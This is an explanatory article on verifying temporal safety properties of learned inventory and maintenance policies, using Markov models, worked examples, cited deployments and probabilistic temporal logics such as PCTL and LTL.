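# Verifying temporal safety properties of learned control and inventory policies

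## Learned policies for ordering, maintenance and control

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a rule, called a policy, for making repeated decisions. It tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy according to the rewards and penalties that follow. Researchers and companies train policies to decide how much stock to order, which machine to service next and how hard to run a cooling plant. Temporal verification checks whether a trained policy meets requirements about what happens over time, for example that the chance of running out of stock at any point in the next 100 days is below 5%. Its methods come from model checking, a field of computer science that uses mathematical models to determine whether a system meets a requirement, or how likely it is to do so.

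Some learned policies already run real operations. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that by October 2025 one managed replenishment for every product on Alibaba's consumer platform. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) mentions successful experiments at Amazon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a policy that chose new settings for the cooling plants of two building sites every five minutes and cut their energy use by 9% and 13%.

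### A daily ordering decision

Suppose a shop sells one perishable product. Each morning the manager counts the stock and places an order, which arrives the next morning. The shop sells the oldest units first and throws away any left at the end of their second day. Each customer who leaves without the product costs the shop 5, and each discarded unit costs 1. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses the same five-to-one ratio for blood bank platelets.

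This morning the shelf holds three units with one day of shelf life left and four with two days left. The manager orders five more. Demand today will be 2, 5 or 9 units, with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Demand | Probability | Result today | Cost today | Shelf tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | one old unit spoils | 1 | 4 old, 5 fresh |
| 5 | 0.5 | no waste, no shortage | 0 | 2 old, 5 fresh |
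| 9 | 0.2 | two customers go without | 10 | 0 old, 5 fresh |

The expected cost today is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.3. The order does not affect this cost, because the five units arrive too late, but it does affect tomorrow's starting stock. If the manager had ordered nothing, the shop would have a 0.2 probability of opening tomorrow with an empty shelf. Because each decision affects the situation in which the manager makes the next one, the manager cannot judge an order by the cost on the day of ordering.

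The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward. The state is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, here the pair (3, 4). The action is the order of five. The transition probability Tr(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, so the table gives Tr((3, 4), order 5, (2, 5)) = 0.5. The reward rew(s, a) scores one step. Operations researchers often use a cost to minimise instead, as in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (Fathi and Lee, 2026), and a reward is then a cost with its sign reversed.

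The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history does not affect the probabilities of what comes next. The modeller has to build the state so that this holds. The state would need a third number for the order on its way if deliveries took two days, and the day of the week if Saturdays were quieter than Mondays. The demand probabilities are also an assumption, and an error in them carries over into every figure computed from the model.

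### Policies and how they are trained

A policy π assigns an action to each state. A simple example is a base-stock policy, in which the manager fixes a target level S and each day orders the difference between S and the total stock on hand and in transit, or nothing if that total exceeds S. If S = 12 and the total is seven, the manager orders five. A neural policy uses a neural network, which takes the numbers that describe the state and computes a score for each action. The strengths of the network's connections, called weights, determine which action scores highest. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026), a study of machine maintenance, used small networks with 12 inputs, two layers of 64 units and seven possible actions. Even a network of that size has more than 5,000 weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether a machine will break down next month.

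Training means searching for weights that make the expected discounted reward as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^{t}\, rew(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, N is the length of the simulated run, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a shortage that costs 5 today counts as about 1.8 if it happens in 100 days and about 0.7 in 200 days. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 here.

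Gross trained the platelet policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and used it again for bridge repair in a second paper, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced the method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy in the simulator and updating its weights. For each action in the recorded runs, it estimates an advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than the policy's usual result from that state. The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Large updates can ruin a working policy, so PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one, and the training objective stops improving once the ratio moves more than, say, 20% in the favourable direction. If the policy ordered five units with probability 0.10 and this went well, raising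 the probability beyond 0.12 in that round does not improve the objective further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any.

PPO makes training steadier, but it adds no safety requirement of its own. Running out of stock enters the procedure only through the reward.

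### From a decision process to a Markov chain

After training, engineers normally freeze the policy's weights and deploy it. The action in each state is then known, so the model reduces to a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state. The chain that π induces has the transition probabilities Tr(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′). This requires a policy whose action depends only on the current state. Gross also assumes that the policy is deterministic, so that each state yields exactly one action, although PPO works with a probability for every action during training.

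A maintenance example from Rawat illustrates how fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. A bus engine has either low or high mileage, and each period the manager keeps it or replaces it. A low-mileage engine that is kept earns 1 and has a 0.5 probability of moving to high mileage. A high-mileage engine that is kept earns 0.2 and stays at high mileage. Replacement costs 0.5 and always gives a low-mileage engine. Under the policy "replace at high mileage", a low-mileage engine is equally likely to stay at low mileage or move to high, and a high-mileage engine is always replaced, so the bus spends two thirds of its periods at low mileage in the long run. Under "never replace", the bus eventually reaches high mileage and stays there.

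An inventory example with invented numbers is enough for calculations by hand. Stock is high, low or empty, and the policy orders a batch whenever stock is low.

| From | to high | to low | to empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| low | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The run high, low, empty has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. No other run from high reaches empty within two days, so the chance of running out in that time is also 0.01.

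The empty state is absorbing, which means that the chain never leaves it. A real shop would restock, but the model omits this so that the probability of being in "empty" on day 100 equals the probability that a stockout has occurred on or before day 100.

### Why anyone learns such policies

Small MDPs do not need reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s, solves them exactly. It gives each state a value V(s), the expected discounted reward from that state onwards under the best possible decisions, and finds the values that satisfy

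$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[rew(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\,V(s')\right]$$

in every state. For the bus engine with γ = 0.9, the values are 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high. Replacing a high-mileage engine is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31 and keeping it 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, so the best policy replaces it.

The number of states is a problem because it grows quickly with shelf life and delivery delay. *Going faster to see further* (Farrington, Li and colleagues, 2023) solved a family of perishable-stock problems where the manager can order between 0 and 10 units a day. With a shelf life of two days and a delivery delay of one, there are 121 states. Each extra day of shelf life or delay multiplies that number by 11, because the state needs one more number with 11 possible values. With five days of shelf life and two of delay, there are 1,771,561 states.

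Each separate item multiplies the number of states in the same way. In *Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control for Deteriorating Civil Infrastructure* (2026), a single structural component has 450 states, so a system of three has 450³, or 91,125,000. The number of possible actions also multiplies, so four repair options per bridge make 64 combinations for three bridges. This growth is unavoidable only when the items interact. Ten unrelated products can be treated as ten small problems. If they compete for space on one van, or if three bridges share one repair budget, the decision about each item depends on the state of all the others.

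The size of problem that can be solved depends on the hardware, and some published claims of infeasibility no longer hold. Farrington and colleagues solved a two-product problem with more than 16 million states in under three and a half hours on a consumer graphics card, after an earlier program on an ordinary processor had failed to finish within a week. They could not solve a blood-bank problem with a shelf life of eight days. On the problems they could solve, simple base-stock-type rules came within 2.5% of the best achievable result, so there has to be a good reason to use a neural policy instead of a one-line rule.

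Reinforcement learning avoids the full enumeration. It updates the policy using only states that occur in simulated runs, and relies on the network to generalize to similar states. The trained policy also runs quickly. In the maintenance study by Lee and colleagues, a planner that searched 20 steps ahead before every decision needed about 90 minutes for one simulated episode, while a PPO policy needed 10 seconds after roughly 68 minutes of training. However, reinforcement learning comes with no guarantees, and Rawat warns that these algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign.

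### Low cost and broken bearings

The same maintenance study shows how badly this can turn out. Six bearings wear out in parallel, and a single crew can service one per step. A service costs 25, and each running bearing costs 1 per step. Lee and colleagues varied the penalty for a failure and compared the planner with policies trained by PPO and by deep Q-learning (DQN), an older method that estimates the value of each action. They barred the planner from any schedule that included a failure. The table gives the results for the setting in which a serviced bearing repeats its recorded wear exactly.

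| Penalty per failure | Planner: cost, failures | DQN: cost, failures | PPO: cost, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49,176, none | 8,134, 6.0 | 15,918, 5.2 |
| 5,000 | 49,176, none | 37,534, 6.0 | 47,427, 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 49,176, none | 66,856, 5.7 | 54,780, 1.2 |

At a penalty of 5,000, the DQN policy costs about a quarter less than the planner but lets every bearing fail. Under the cost formula, a failed bearing has no running costs, so six early failures save around 40,000 over an episode. Doing no maintenance remains cheaper than the planner's schedule until the penalty approaches 7,000.

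At 10,000 that explanation no longer applies, and the bearings still fail. Lee and colleagues offer the discount factor as a plausible but unproven cause, because the bearings last between 515 and 2,803 steps, far beyond an effective horizon of 100. But discounting can hardly be the full explanation. One step before a failure, it reduces the penalty by only 1%, and the network receives each bearing's remaining life as an input. An exact solution of the same discounted problem would send the crew in time, so training must have failed to find it.

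A policy's cost figure can look acceptable even if the reward penalizes failure too little or the training run went wrong, and it does not show which of these happened. Yet Gross reviewed earlier work on learned ordering policies and found that developers had tested them only with simulated cost metrics. A hospital or railway that means to rely on such a policy needs to know how likely stock is to run out, or a bearing to fail, before a given date.

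## What average cost and service metrics measure, and what they leave out

Developers usually judge a learned ordering policy by an aggregate metric, such as mean cost per day or the share of days without stock, averaged over time, simulated runs or products. A temporal property concerns the order or timing of events in a run, such as whether the shop runs out within the next 100 days or whether a stockout lasts five days or more. Two policies can have the same averages but very different temporal properties.

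### Four metrics from five days of trading

The table follows one product for five days. Deliveries arrive before opening on days 3 and 5.

| Day | Stock at opening | Demand | Sold | Left at closing | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The usual score in research is the mean cost per period. The modeller chooses a holding cost h for each unit left over and a shortage cost p for each unit of unmet demand. If the shop opens day t with stock I_t and customers want d_t units, the cost of that day is

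$$c_t = h\,\max(I_t - d_t,\,0) + p\,\max(d_t - I_t,\,0)$$

With h = 1 and p = 4, the 17 leftover units cost 17 and the two missing units cost 8, for a total of 25, or 5 per day.

The fill rate is the share of demand that the shop meets from stock, here 28 of 30 units, or 93%. The stockout rate is the share of days with a stockout, which *DeepStock* counts whenever demand equals or exceeds stock. Days 2 and 4 both count, so the rate is 40%, although the shop met all demand on day 2. Turnover time measures how long a unit stays on the shelf. It is the average closing stock divided by average daily sales, here 3.4/5.6, or about 0.6 days. Retailers want it to be low because unsold stock ties up money.

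A simulator generates every column of this table, so a researcher can compute all four metrics and average them over thousands of runs. In a real shop, the demand column has gaps because customers who find an empty shelf usually leave no record. The shop therefore cannot observe the fill rate or the shortage cost. *DeepStock* gives this as one reason why Alibaba evaluates its policies by stockout rate and turnover time. For training, Alibaba uses the time at which a product sold out to estimate the missing demand.

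Companies can also test a policy on past data. Maggiar and colleagues treat demand as independent of the shop's orders, so engineers can replay recorded demand against any policy. Replaying a million products gives a precise average, but each product has only one recorded history, which isn't enough to estimate how likely that product is to run out.

Each of the four metrics is a sum over days or a ratio of two such sums, so the order of the days doesn't affect it. Moving the fourth row next to the second would turn two separate sold-out days into a two-day stockout without changing any of the metrics.

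### How researchers and companies have judged learned policies

In reinforcement learning, as Rawat explains, evaluating a policy means estimating its expected return, which is an average. Inventory researchers adopted the same practice. In an early comparison, *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (first circulated in 2018, published in a journal in 2022), Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues trained neural policies with A3C, an older algorithm related to PPO. In their main problem, a shop loses any demand it cannot meet, demand averages five units per period, and deliveries take two to four periods. They ran each trained policy on 100 simulated paths of 100,000 periods and compared its mean cost with the exact optimum.

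The learned policies cost between 3.0% and 6.7% more than the optimum, while a base-stock rule with a cap on the order size stayed within 1.5%. In a second problem, where the shop could also buy from a faster, more expensive supplier, the learned policies came within 2% of the optimum. The comparison uses only mean cost, although the ten million periods simulated for each policy also show when every stockout occurred and how long it lasted.

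*AI in Inventory Management* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2026) describes results in real operations as mixed so far. The deployment at Alibaba is among the best documented. The company trains and tests its policies on a weighted sum of stockout rate and turnover time, in which one percentage point of stockout rate counts as much as about two days of turnover time. This weight can decide which method scores better. One test, on 5,000 products with data from February to April 2025, compared the method Alibaba later used with one that adjusts the policy directly through a differentiable simulator. The best version of the simulator-based method had a turnover time 2.81 days shorter but a stockout rate 2.18 percentage points higher. Under Alibaba's weighting, 2.81 days are equivalent to about 1.4 percentage points, so the simulator-based method scored worse overall.

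The live evidence in *DeepStock* starts with a July 2024 pilot on 10% of imported products. Relative to the other 90%, their stockout rate fell by 0.83 points and their turnover time by 9.53 days. Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems, and such products tend to improve anyway, so the pilot probably overstates the effect.

In April 2025 the company extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left too few products for a comparison group, so the team simulated what the previous algorithm would have done with the delivery times that actually occurred. Relative to that simulation, the new policy shortened average turnover time by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in the stockout rate. Assuming an average inventory worth 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimates that the policy reduced the stock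 it needed by 350 million yuan and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

In July and August 2025, turnover time for imported products was 20% lower than a year earlier, but this comparison does not control for other changes between the two years. The full deployment of October 2025 covers more than one million product-warehouse combinations.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, report a 30-day experiment that JD.com, another Chinese retailer, ran in September 2025. Their network first learns to imitate the orders of an optimisation model, and reinforcement learning then refines it. The network controlled 331 snack products in 3,899 product-warehouse combinations. Managers chose the products, and the researchers matched these with similar products that stayed on the existing algorithm. To account for existing differences between the two groups, the researchers also compared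 how each group had changed since September 2024.

| Metric | Difference from control group, September 2025 | Difference in the change since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover time | −5.27 days | −4.07 days |
| In-stock rate (share of days without a stockout) | +2.29% | +0.47% |
| Holding cost | −29.95% | −18.35 points |

Most of the gain in turnover time remains in the second comparison, but most of the gain in the in-stock rate disappears. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining 0.47% is more than chance. They left the cost of lost sales out of the live results because they could not observe it.

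Neither company has published how long its products stayed out of stock or how likely a product was to run out before a given date.

### Two policies with the same stockout rate

An example with invented numbers shows how much an average can leave out. Under policy A, a shop that has stock today runs out tomorrow with probability 0.02 and always recovers the day after. Under policy B, the shop runs out with probability only 0.002 a day, but once out of stock it recovers with probability 0.1 a day. Each policy gives a Markov chain with two states, in stock and out of stock.

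In the long run, the shop enters the out-of-stock state as often as it leaves it. If p is the chance of running out, r the chance of recovering and x the long-run share of days without stock, this means that (1 − x)p = xr, so

$$x = \frac{p}{p + r}$$

The fraction of days without stock is 0.02/1.02 for policy A and 0.002/0.102 for policy B, and both equal 1/51, or about 1.96%. If every day without stock costs the same, the two policies also have the same mean cost.

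A shop that starts with stock has at least one stockout within 100 days with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.867 under A and 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.181 under B. However, every stockout under A lasts one day, while stockouts under B last ten days on average. Under B, 66% of stockouts last five days or more, because the shop fails to recover four times in a row with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

A requirement can also combine stockout length with a time horizon, for example by limiting the chance that a stockout of at least five days occurs within 100 days. To compute this chance, the modeller adds states that count consecutive days without stock. The chance is 0 for A and 0.118 for B.

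| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Out of stock on less than 2% of days in the long run | 1.96%: met | 1.96%: met |
| Less than a 20% chance of any stockout within 100 days | 86.7%: failed | 18.1%: met |
| Less than a 5% chance of a stockout of five days or more within 100 days | 0%: met | 11.8%: failed |

The better policy therefore depends on the requirement. A factory that has to stop and restart its production line whenever a part is missing would prefer B, while a clinic that can borrow a drug for one day but not for a week would prefer A.

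Averages can also give too little weight to the days that matter most. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on data from a major sales promotion. The version that followed the optimisation model built up too little stock beforehand, because that model optimises the result over the whole period and ordinary days make up most of the data. This version reduced stockout costs by 14.0% compared with JD.com's existing algorithm, and by 17.6% after further training on a small set of expert decisions.

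### What to measure and how to compute it

An evaluation can measure an average or a temporal property, and it can estimate either one from sampled runs or compute it from every state of the model. All four combinations exist, but critics of average-cost evaluation often treat the two choices as one.

| | From sampled runs | From the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean cost of the learned policies of Gijsbrechts and colleagues | Mean cost of the simple rules they used for comparison |
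| Temporal property | Share of simulated runs with a stockout within 100 days | 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ for policy A |

Gijsbrechts and colleagues estimated the mean cost of the neural policies by simulation. For most of the simple rules, they instead calculated it from the long-run probability of every state in the Markov chain. This removes the sampling error, but the mean cost still does not show how long stockouts last.

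A developer can also use simulation to estimate how likely a temporal property is to hold. In 1,000 simulated runs of policy A, about 867 would contain a stockout within 100 days, which estimates the probability with a standard error of about one percentage point. Estimating such a probability from samples, with a stated error and confidence, is called statistical model checking. A probabilistic model checker instead computes the probability from the whole model. Sampling is harder for rare events, since an event with a probability of one in a million will most likely not occur in 1,000 runs.

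A calculation that uses no random sampling can still be approximate. *QPLEX Decision Processes* (Dieker, Hackman and colleagues, 2026) calculates, without random sampling, how the probabilities of different queue lengths change over time, so repeating the calculation gives the same answer. But it keeps the number of states small by assuming that some quantities are independent, which makes the answer an approximation.

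### Tail measures and service-level constraints

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common way to make training and evaluation account for bad outcomes, which is to limit the expected total of some cost. The limit is explicit, but it still applies to an average. Over 100 days that begin with stock, the expected number of days without stock is 1.96 under policy A and 1.79 under policy B, so both policies satisfy a limit of two days.

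Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst cases, for example of the worst 5% of runs. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use a standard formula for it. For a loss Z and a share β of worst cases,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\beta}(Z) = \min_{t}\left\{\,t + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - t,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

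Let Z be the number of days without stock in a 100-day run, and let β be 5%. For policy B, the minimum lies at t = 13 days. The excess of Z over 13 days, averaged over all runs, is 0.433 days, so the CVaR is 13 + 0.433/0.05 = 21.7 days. For policy A, the CVaR is 5.2 days. Policy A would meet a CVaR limit of ten days and policy B would not, although they have the same stockout rate. Kushwaha and colleagues mention a similar use in supply chains, where a CVaR limit on stockout penalties guards against large cumulative shortages when demand spikes.

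But the result depends on which quantity is totalled. If Z is the total number of days without stock, five separate one-day stockouts count the same as one five-day stockout. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues apply CVaR to the rewards of individual steps instead of the total over a run, so that a good total cannot compensate for very bad steps. This version depends only on how often each state and action occurs, with later steps discounted. If a day without stock costs 1 and γ is 0.99, it gives 0.39 per step for policy A and 0.36 for policy B, which slightly favours B. The CVaR of the total clearly favours A, so the choice of version can reverse the ranking.

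Service-level constraints set a minimum standard for availability. Zhao and colleagues' optimisation model minimises the value of the stock subject to a cap on total lost sales across all product categories and the whole planning period. The cap prevents the model from saving money by holding too little stock overall. However, total lost sales can stay under the cap even if a single category loses most of its sales in one week.

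Other constraints apply to each point in time. Dieker and colleagues consider queues in which waiting times must stay below a bound with high probability. A comparable rule for a shop would cap the chance of being out of stock on any given day at 2%. Policies A and B both satisfy this rule every day, yet under A the shop has an 86.7% chance of running out at least once in 100 days. Daily limits do little to restrict the chance of running out over the whole period. Adding up 100 daily chances of 2% gives an upper bound of 200%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

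Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a constraint that comes close to a temporal property. The modeller assigns a cost of 1 when a run first enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is essentially the probability of failure. Discounting changes this value. With γ = 0.99 and a first stockout as the failure, the expected discounted cost is 0.66 for policy A and 0.17 for policy B, whereas the probability of a stockout within 100 days is 0.867 for A and 0.181 for B, and the probability of ever running out is 1 for both. If the modeller removes the discount and stops counting after day 100, the expected cost equals the 100-day probability.

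### When averages are enough

A retailer of Alibaba's size has good reason to judge policies by averages. With a million combinations of product and warehouse, a stockout rate of 1.96% on a single day would have a standard error of only 0.014 percentage points if stockouts were independent. The true error is larger because holidays and promotions affect many products at once, but averaging over several months reduces it.

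Averages also fit the business aim. Profits and capital costs add up across products and days, and a customer who cannot get one brand of biscuits will often buy another, so a single stockout is tolerable and trying to prevent every one would waste money. Averages also make training easier, because a cost that adds up over time gives the learning algorithm a reward signal for each action. And a company can measure its stockout rate and turnover time from its own records, without relying on a model of demand.

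Temporal properties can share this last advantage. If a million products all behaved as under policy B, about 118,000 would have a stockout of five days or more within 100 days, and the company could count these in the same records. Large retailers can therefore check many temporal properties after the fact, so the main reason to rely on averages is that they match what the business wants.

A hospital with one store of platelets, however, has only one run to observe, and a single shortage can harm a patient.

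## Writing a safety requirement as a temporal formula

A hospital might require that its store of platelets has less than a 5% chance of running out in the next 100 days. Before a program can check this, someone has to write it in a language with an exact meaning. The usual choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. They wanted to state, for example, that a service follows a request within two seconds with a probability of at least 98%. In PCTL, the hospital's requirement is

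$$P_{<0.05}\,(F^{\le 100}\ \textit{empty})$$

Here *empty* is a label for states, F≤100 means "at some point within 100 steps", and P<0.05 requires the probability of this to be below 5%. Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm and PRISM accept such formulas. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is an introduction to Storm, and PRISM's *Property Specification* defines the operators below.

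### Labels and paths

A label is a named condition that holds in some states but not others. The modeller defines it from the numbers that make up the state. In Gross's platelet model, a state is *empty* if the total stock is zero and *full* if the stock equals the storage limit of 30 units.

Labels can also depend on a threshold. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a model with 716 clinical states, each representing a cluster of similar patient conditions. A state has the label *high_sofa* if its SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, is above the 75th percentile. This score is the cluster's average, so a patient in a state without the label may still have a high score.

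A path is one possible run of the Markov chain, written as an infinite sequence of states. A path formula is true or false of each path, and its probability is the total probability of the paths for which it is true. Some checks, by contrast, look only at single decisions, such as whether a robot ever drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls these checks step-wise and points out that a policy can pass them at every step and still fail over a long run as small errors add up.

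### The operators

The chain from the first section, with high, low and empty stock, illustrates each operator. From high, stock becomes low the next day with probability 0.1. From low, it returns to high with probability 0.7, stays low with probability 0.2 and runs out with probability 0.1. The symbol ¬ means "not".

| Path formula | True of a run if | Probability from high |
|---|---|---|
| X low (next) | stock is low tomorrow | 0.1 |
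| F≤3 empty (eventually) | stock is empty at some point within three days | 0.021 |
| G≤3 ¬empty (always) | stock is not empty at any point within three days | 0.979 |
| high U≤2 low (until) | stock becomes low within two days and is high until then | 0.19 |

Without a step bound, F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until") apply to the whole infinite run. "Eventually" is a special case of "until" with no condition on the states before the event. "Always not empty" is true exactly when "eventually empty" is false, which is why the probabilities 0.021 and 0.979 add up to 1.

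The until operator, U, requires its second condition to hold at some point, so a run in which stock stays high forever does not satisfy "high U low". PRISM also has a weak until operator, W, which allows the formula "high W low", which the same run satisfies.

The P operator turns a path formula into a yes-or-no requirement. Users can also ask for the probability by writing P=? in place of the bound. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, notes that PCTL does not formally permit this query, although Storm can answer it. The resulting probability can be checked against any bound on the same path formula. For example, a probability of 0.021 meets a limit of 5% but exceeds a limit of 2%.

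The result depends on the starting state. In the example, the chance of running out within two days is 0.01 from high stock but 0.12 from low stock, so the 5% limit holds only from high stock. By default, PRISM reports the result for the model's initial state. Users who want the requirement to hold from every reachable state must specify this explicitly.

If no policy has been fixed, P<0.05 must hold for every possible policy, so the checker computes the highest probability that any policy can produce. The sepsis study uses this maximum for a desirable outcome instead. Its query Pmax=? (¬high_sofa U survived) gives the highest probability that any treatment policy can achieve of surviving without passing through a high-severity state.

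Engineers often want an expected time as well, such as the average number of days until the first stockout. The original PCTL has no operator for this. As *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) recounts, researchers added costs and rewards to such logics later, and an expected time is simply an expected total in which each step counts as 1. Gross writes it as T=? (F empty). If m_h and m_l are the expected times from high and low stock, they satisfy

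$$m_h = 1 + 0.9\,m_h + 0.1\,m_l, \qquad m_l = 1 + 0.7\,m_h + 0.2\,m_l$$

which gives 90 days from high and 80 from low. Ninety days may sound comfortable, but the chance of running out within the first 30 is 28%. An expected time is also infinite whenever the event is not certain to happen. If one run in a thousand never reaches a stockout, the answer is infinity, even if all the others run out within a week.

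### Five requirements and their formulas

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance of running out within 100 days | P<0.05 (F≤100 empty) |
| At least a 99% chance that stock is never full within 100 days | P≥0.99 (G≤100 ¬full) |
| Less than a 1% chance of a stockout within 100 days without an earlier low-stock warning | P<0.01 (¬low U≤100 empty) |
| In every stockout, at least a 95% chance of recovery within three days | P≥1 (G (empty ⇒ P≥0.95 (F≤3 ¬empty))) |
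| Less than a 5% chance of an outage of five days or more within 100 days | P<0.05 (F≤100 long_outage), with a day counter |

A stricter version of the second requirement is P≥1 (G ¬full), which holds only if the policy can never reach a full state. Parker (2011), in the lectures *Probabilistic Model Checking*, explains that whether such a probability-one requirement holds in a finite chain depends only on which transitions are possible. Errors in the demand probabilities therefore don't affect the answer, provided that the model gives every possible demand a nonzero probability.

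The third formula describes the bad runs, in which stock reaches empty without ever having been low. Describing the good runs instead, as "not empty until low", or ¬empty U≤100 low, would count the best runs as failures, because that formula is false when stock stays high for all 100 days.

The fourth formula contains one P operator inside another. The inner part is a condition on a single state, and the outer part requires that condition to hold in every empty state the chain can reach. Policy A from the previous section satisfies the formula because the shop always recovers the next day. Under policy B, the shop recovers with probability 0.1 each day, so its chance of recovery within three days is only 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

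### Long outages and linear temporal logic

The fifth requirement needs extra work because every temporal operator in PCTL must have its own P directly around it, so the modeller cannot write "eventually, five empty days in a row" as a single path formula. Adding an inner P changes the meaning. Under policy B, an outage that has just begun lasts at least four more days with probability 0.656. The formula F≤100 (P≥0.5 (G≤4 empty)) is therefore true of every run with a stockout, and its probability is 0.181. With an inner bound of 0.7, the probability is 0. No inner bound gives 0.118, the actual probability of an outage of five days or more.

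One solution is to count consecutive days without stock in the state, as in the previous section, and to stop the counter permanently at five. The label *long_outage* marks any state where the counter is five. Policy B's chain grows from two states to six, and an ordinary "eventually" formula now gives 0.118. PRISM's developers recommend something similar for recording whether an action has occurred. They add a small "checker" module that follows the model without changing its timing or probabilities.

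The other solution is linear temporal logic (LTL), in which temporal operators can follow each other freely within one path formula. The long outage becomes F≤96 (G≤4 empty), which is true if stock is empty on some day up to day 96 and on the four days after it. The modeller puts a single P around the whole formula. To check it, a program translates the formula into an automaton that tracks how much of the pattern a run has completed, then combines the automaton with the model. Here the automaton does much the same job as the day counter. In general, as Marzari and colleagues warn, the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

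LTL on its own has no probabilities, and a system satisfies a formula only if every run does. Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) checked learned controllers this way in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*. For a pendulum, they required that whenever the angle is negative, the angular velocity eventually becomes positive. The check failed, but their method had simplified the system in a way that added runs that violate the formula, so the failure does not prove the controller was at fault.

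PCTL can in turn express requirements that LTL cannot, including the recovery rule in the table. The closest LTL version is G (empty ⇒ F≤3 ¬empty) with one P around it, which measures the probability that every stockout in a run ends within three days. If each stockout independently has a 95% chance of ending within three days, the PCTL rule holds, but the chance that all the stockouts in a period with 20 of them end in time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A hospital has to decide whether its 95% requirement applies to each stockout or to the whole period.

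### Why the horizon matters

A shop has no natural end date, so it risks running out of stock for as long as it trades. Under policy B, the chance of at least one stockout is 18.1% within 100 days, 86.5% within 1,000 days and 99.9% within ten years. With no time limit, it is 100%. More generally, Parker states that a run of a finite chain will, with probability 1, enter a group of states that it never leaves and visit each of them infinitely often. If every such group contains a state with no stock, the shop is certain to run out eventually.

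The unbounded requirement P<0.05 (F empty) therefore fails for both policies A and B, and it cannot distinguish a shop that runs out weekly from one that runs out once a century. Unbounded formulas suit processes that end, such as the sepsis model, where every treatment ends in survival or death and it makes sense to ask which comes first.

The probability limit also needs a stated time horizon. If a policy has a 0.05% chance of a stockout each day, the chance of at least one stockout is 4.9% over 100 days, which meets a 5% limit, but 16.7% over a year, which does not. For systems that run indefinitely, PRISM also has an operator, S, for the long-run share of time spent in a state. S=? (empty) returns the usual stockout rate, 1.96% for both A and B, so the same language can express both aggregate metrics and temporal properties.

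### A bound instead of a penalty

Training normally discourages stockouts through a penalty in the reward. Suppose extra stock costs 300 over 100 days and lowers the chance of running out from 18% to 4%. If the designer charges a one-off penalty K for running out, the extra stock saves 0.14K on average, so it pays only if K exceeds about 2,140. With a penalty of 3,000, the safer policy has the higher expected reward, but if storage costs double, the policy with the 18% risk does. That policy violates the formula P<0.05 (F≤100 empty) at either storage price, because the formula requires the chance of running out within 100 days to be below 5%.

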